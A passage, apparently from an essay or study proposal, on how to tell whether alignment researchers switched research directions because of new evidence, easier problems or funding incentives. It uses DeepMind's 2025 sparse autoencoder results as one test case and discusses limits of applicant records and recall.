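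Switching because of new evidence and switching to easier problems would produce the same row in the table, so the study would need to look at what people did just before they switched. If Wentworth's account is right, many of those who switched had tried a theoretical problem and got nowhere, and people with less technical training were more likely to switch. If new evidence caused the switches, they should cluster after striking new results, such as the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, and include people whose theoretical work was going well.

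Reactions to bad news about a popular method would be another useful test. Google DeepMind published disappointing results for sparse autoencoders in 2025 and said it would give them lower priority. Hobbyists training autoencoders at home lost no money as a result. If they gave up autoencoders as quickly as grantees did, they were probably responding to the results or to DeepMind's reputation. Comparing those who had tried the method themselves with those who had only read about it might help distinguish these explanations.

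Funders would have to ask rejected applicants for permission to use their records, and many would probably refuse. Finding enough people who never sought pay would be even harder, since someone who cares enough to do alignment research for years usually wants to do it full-time. Asking them in 2026 whether they ever hoped for a job would also be unreliable, because they might remember whatever suits them now. The camp's old application forms might be a better source, if they included a question about career plans, because applicants filled them in before they knew how things would turn out.
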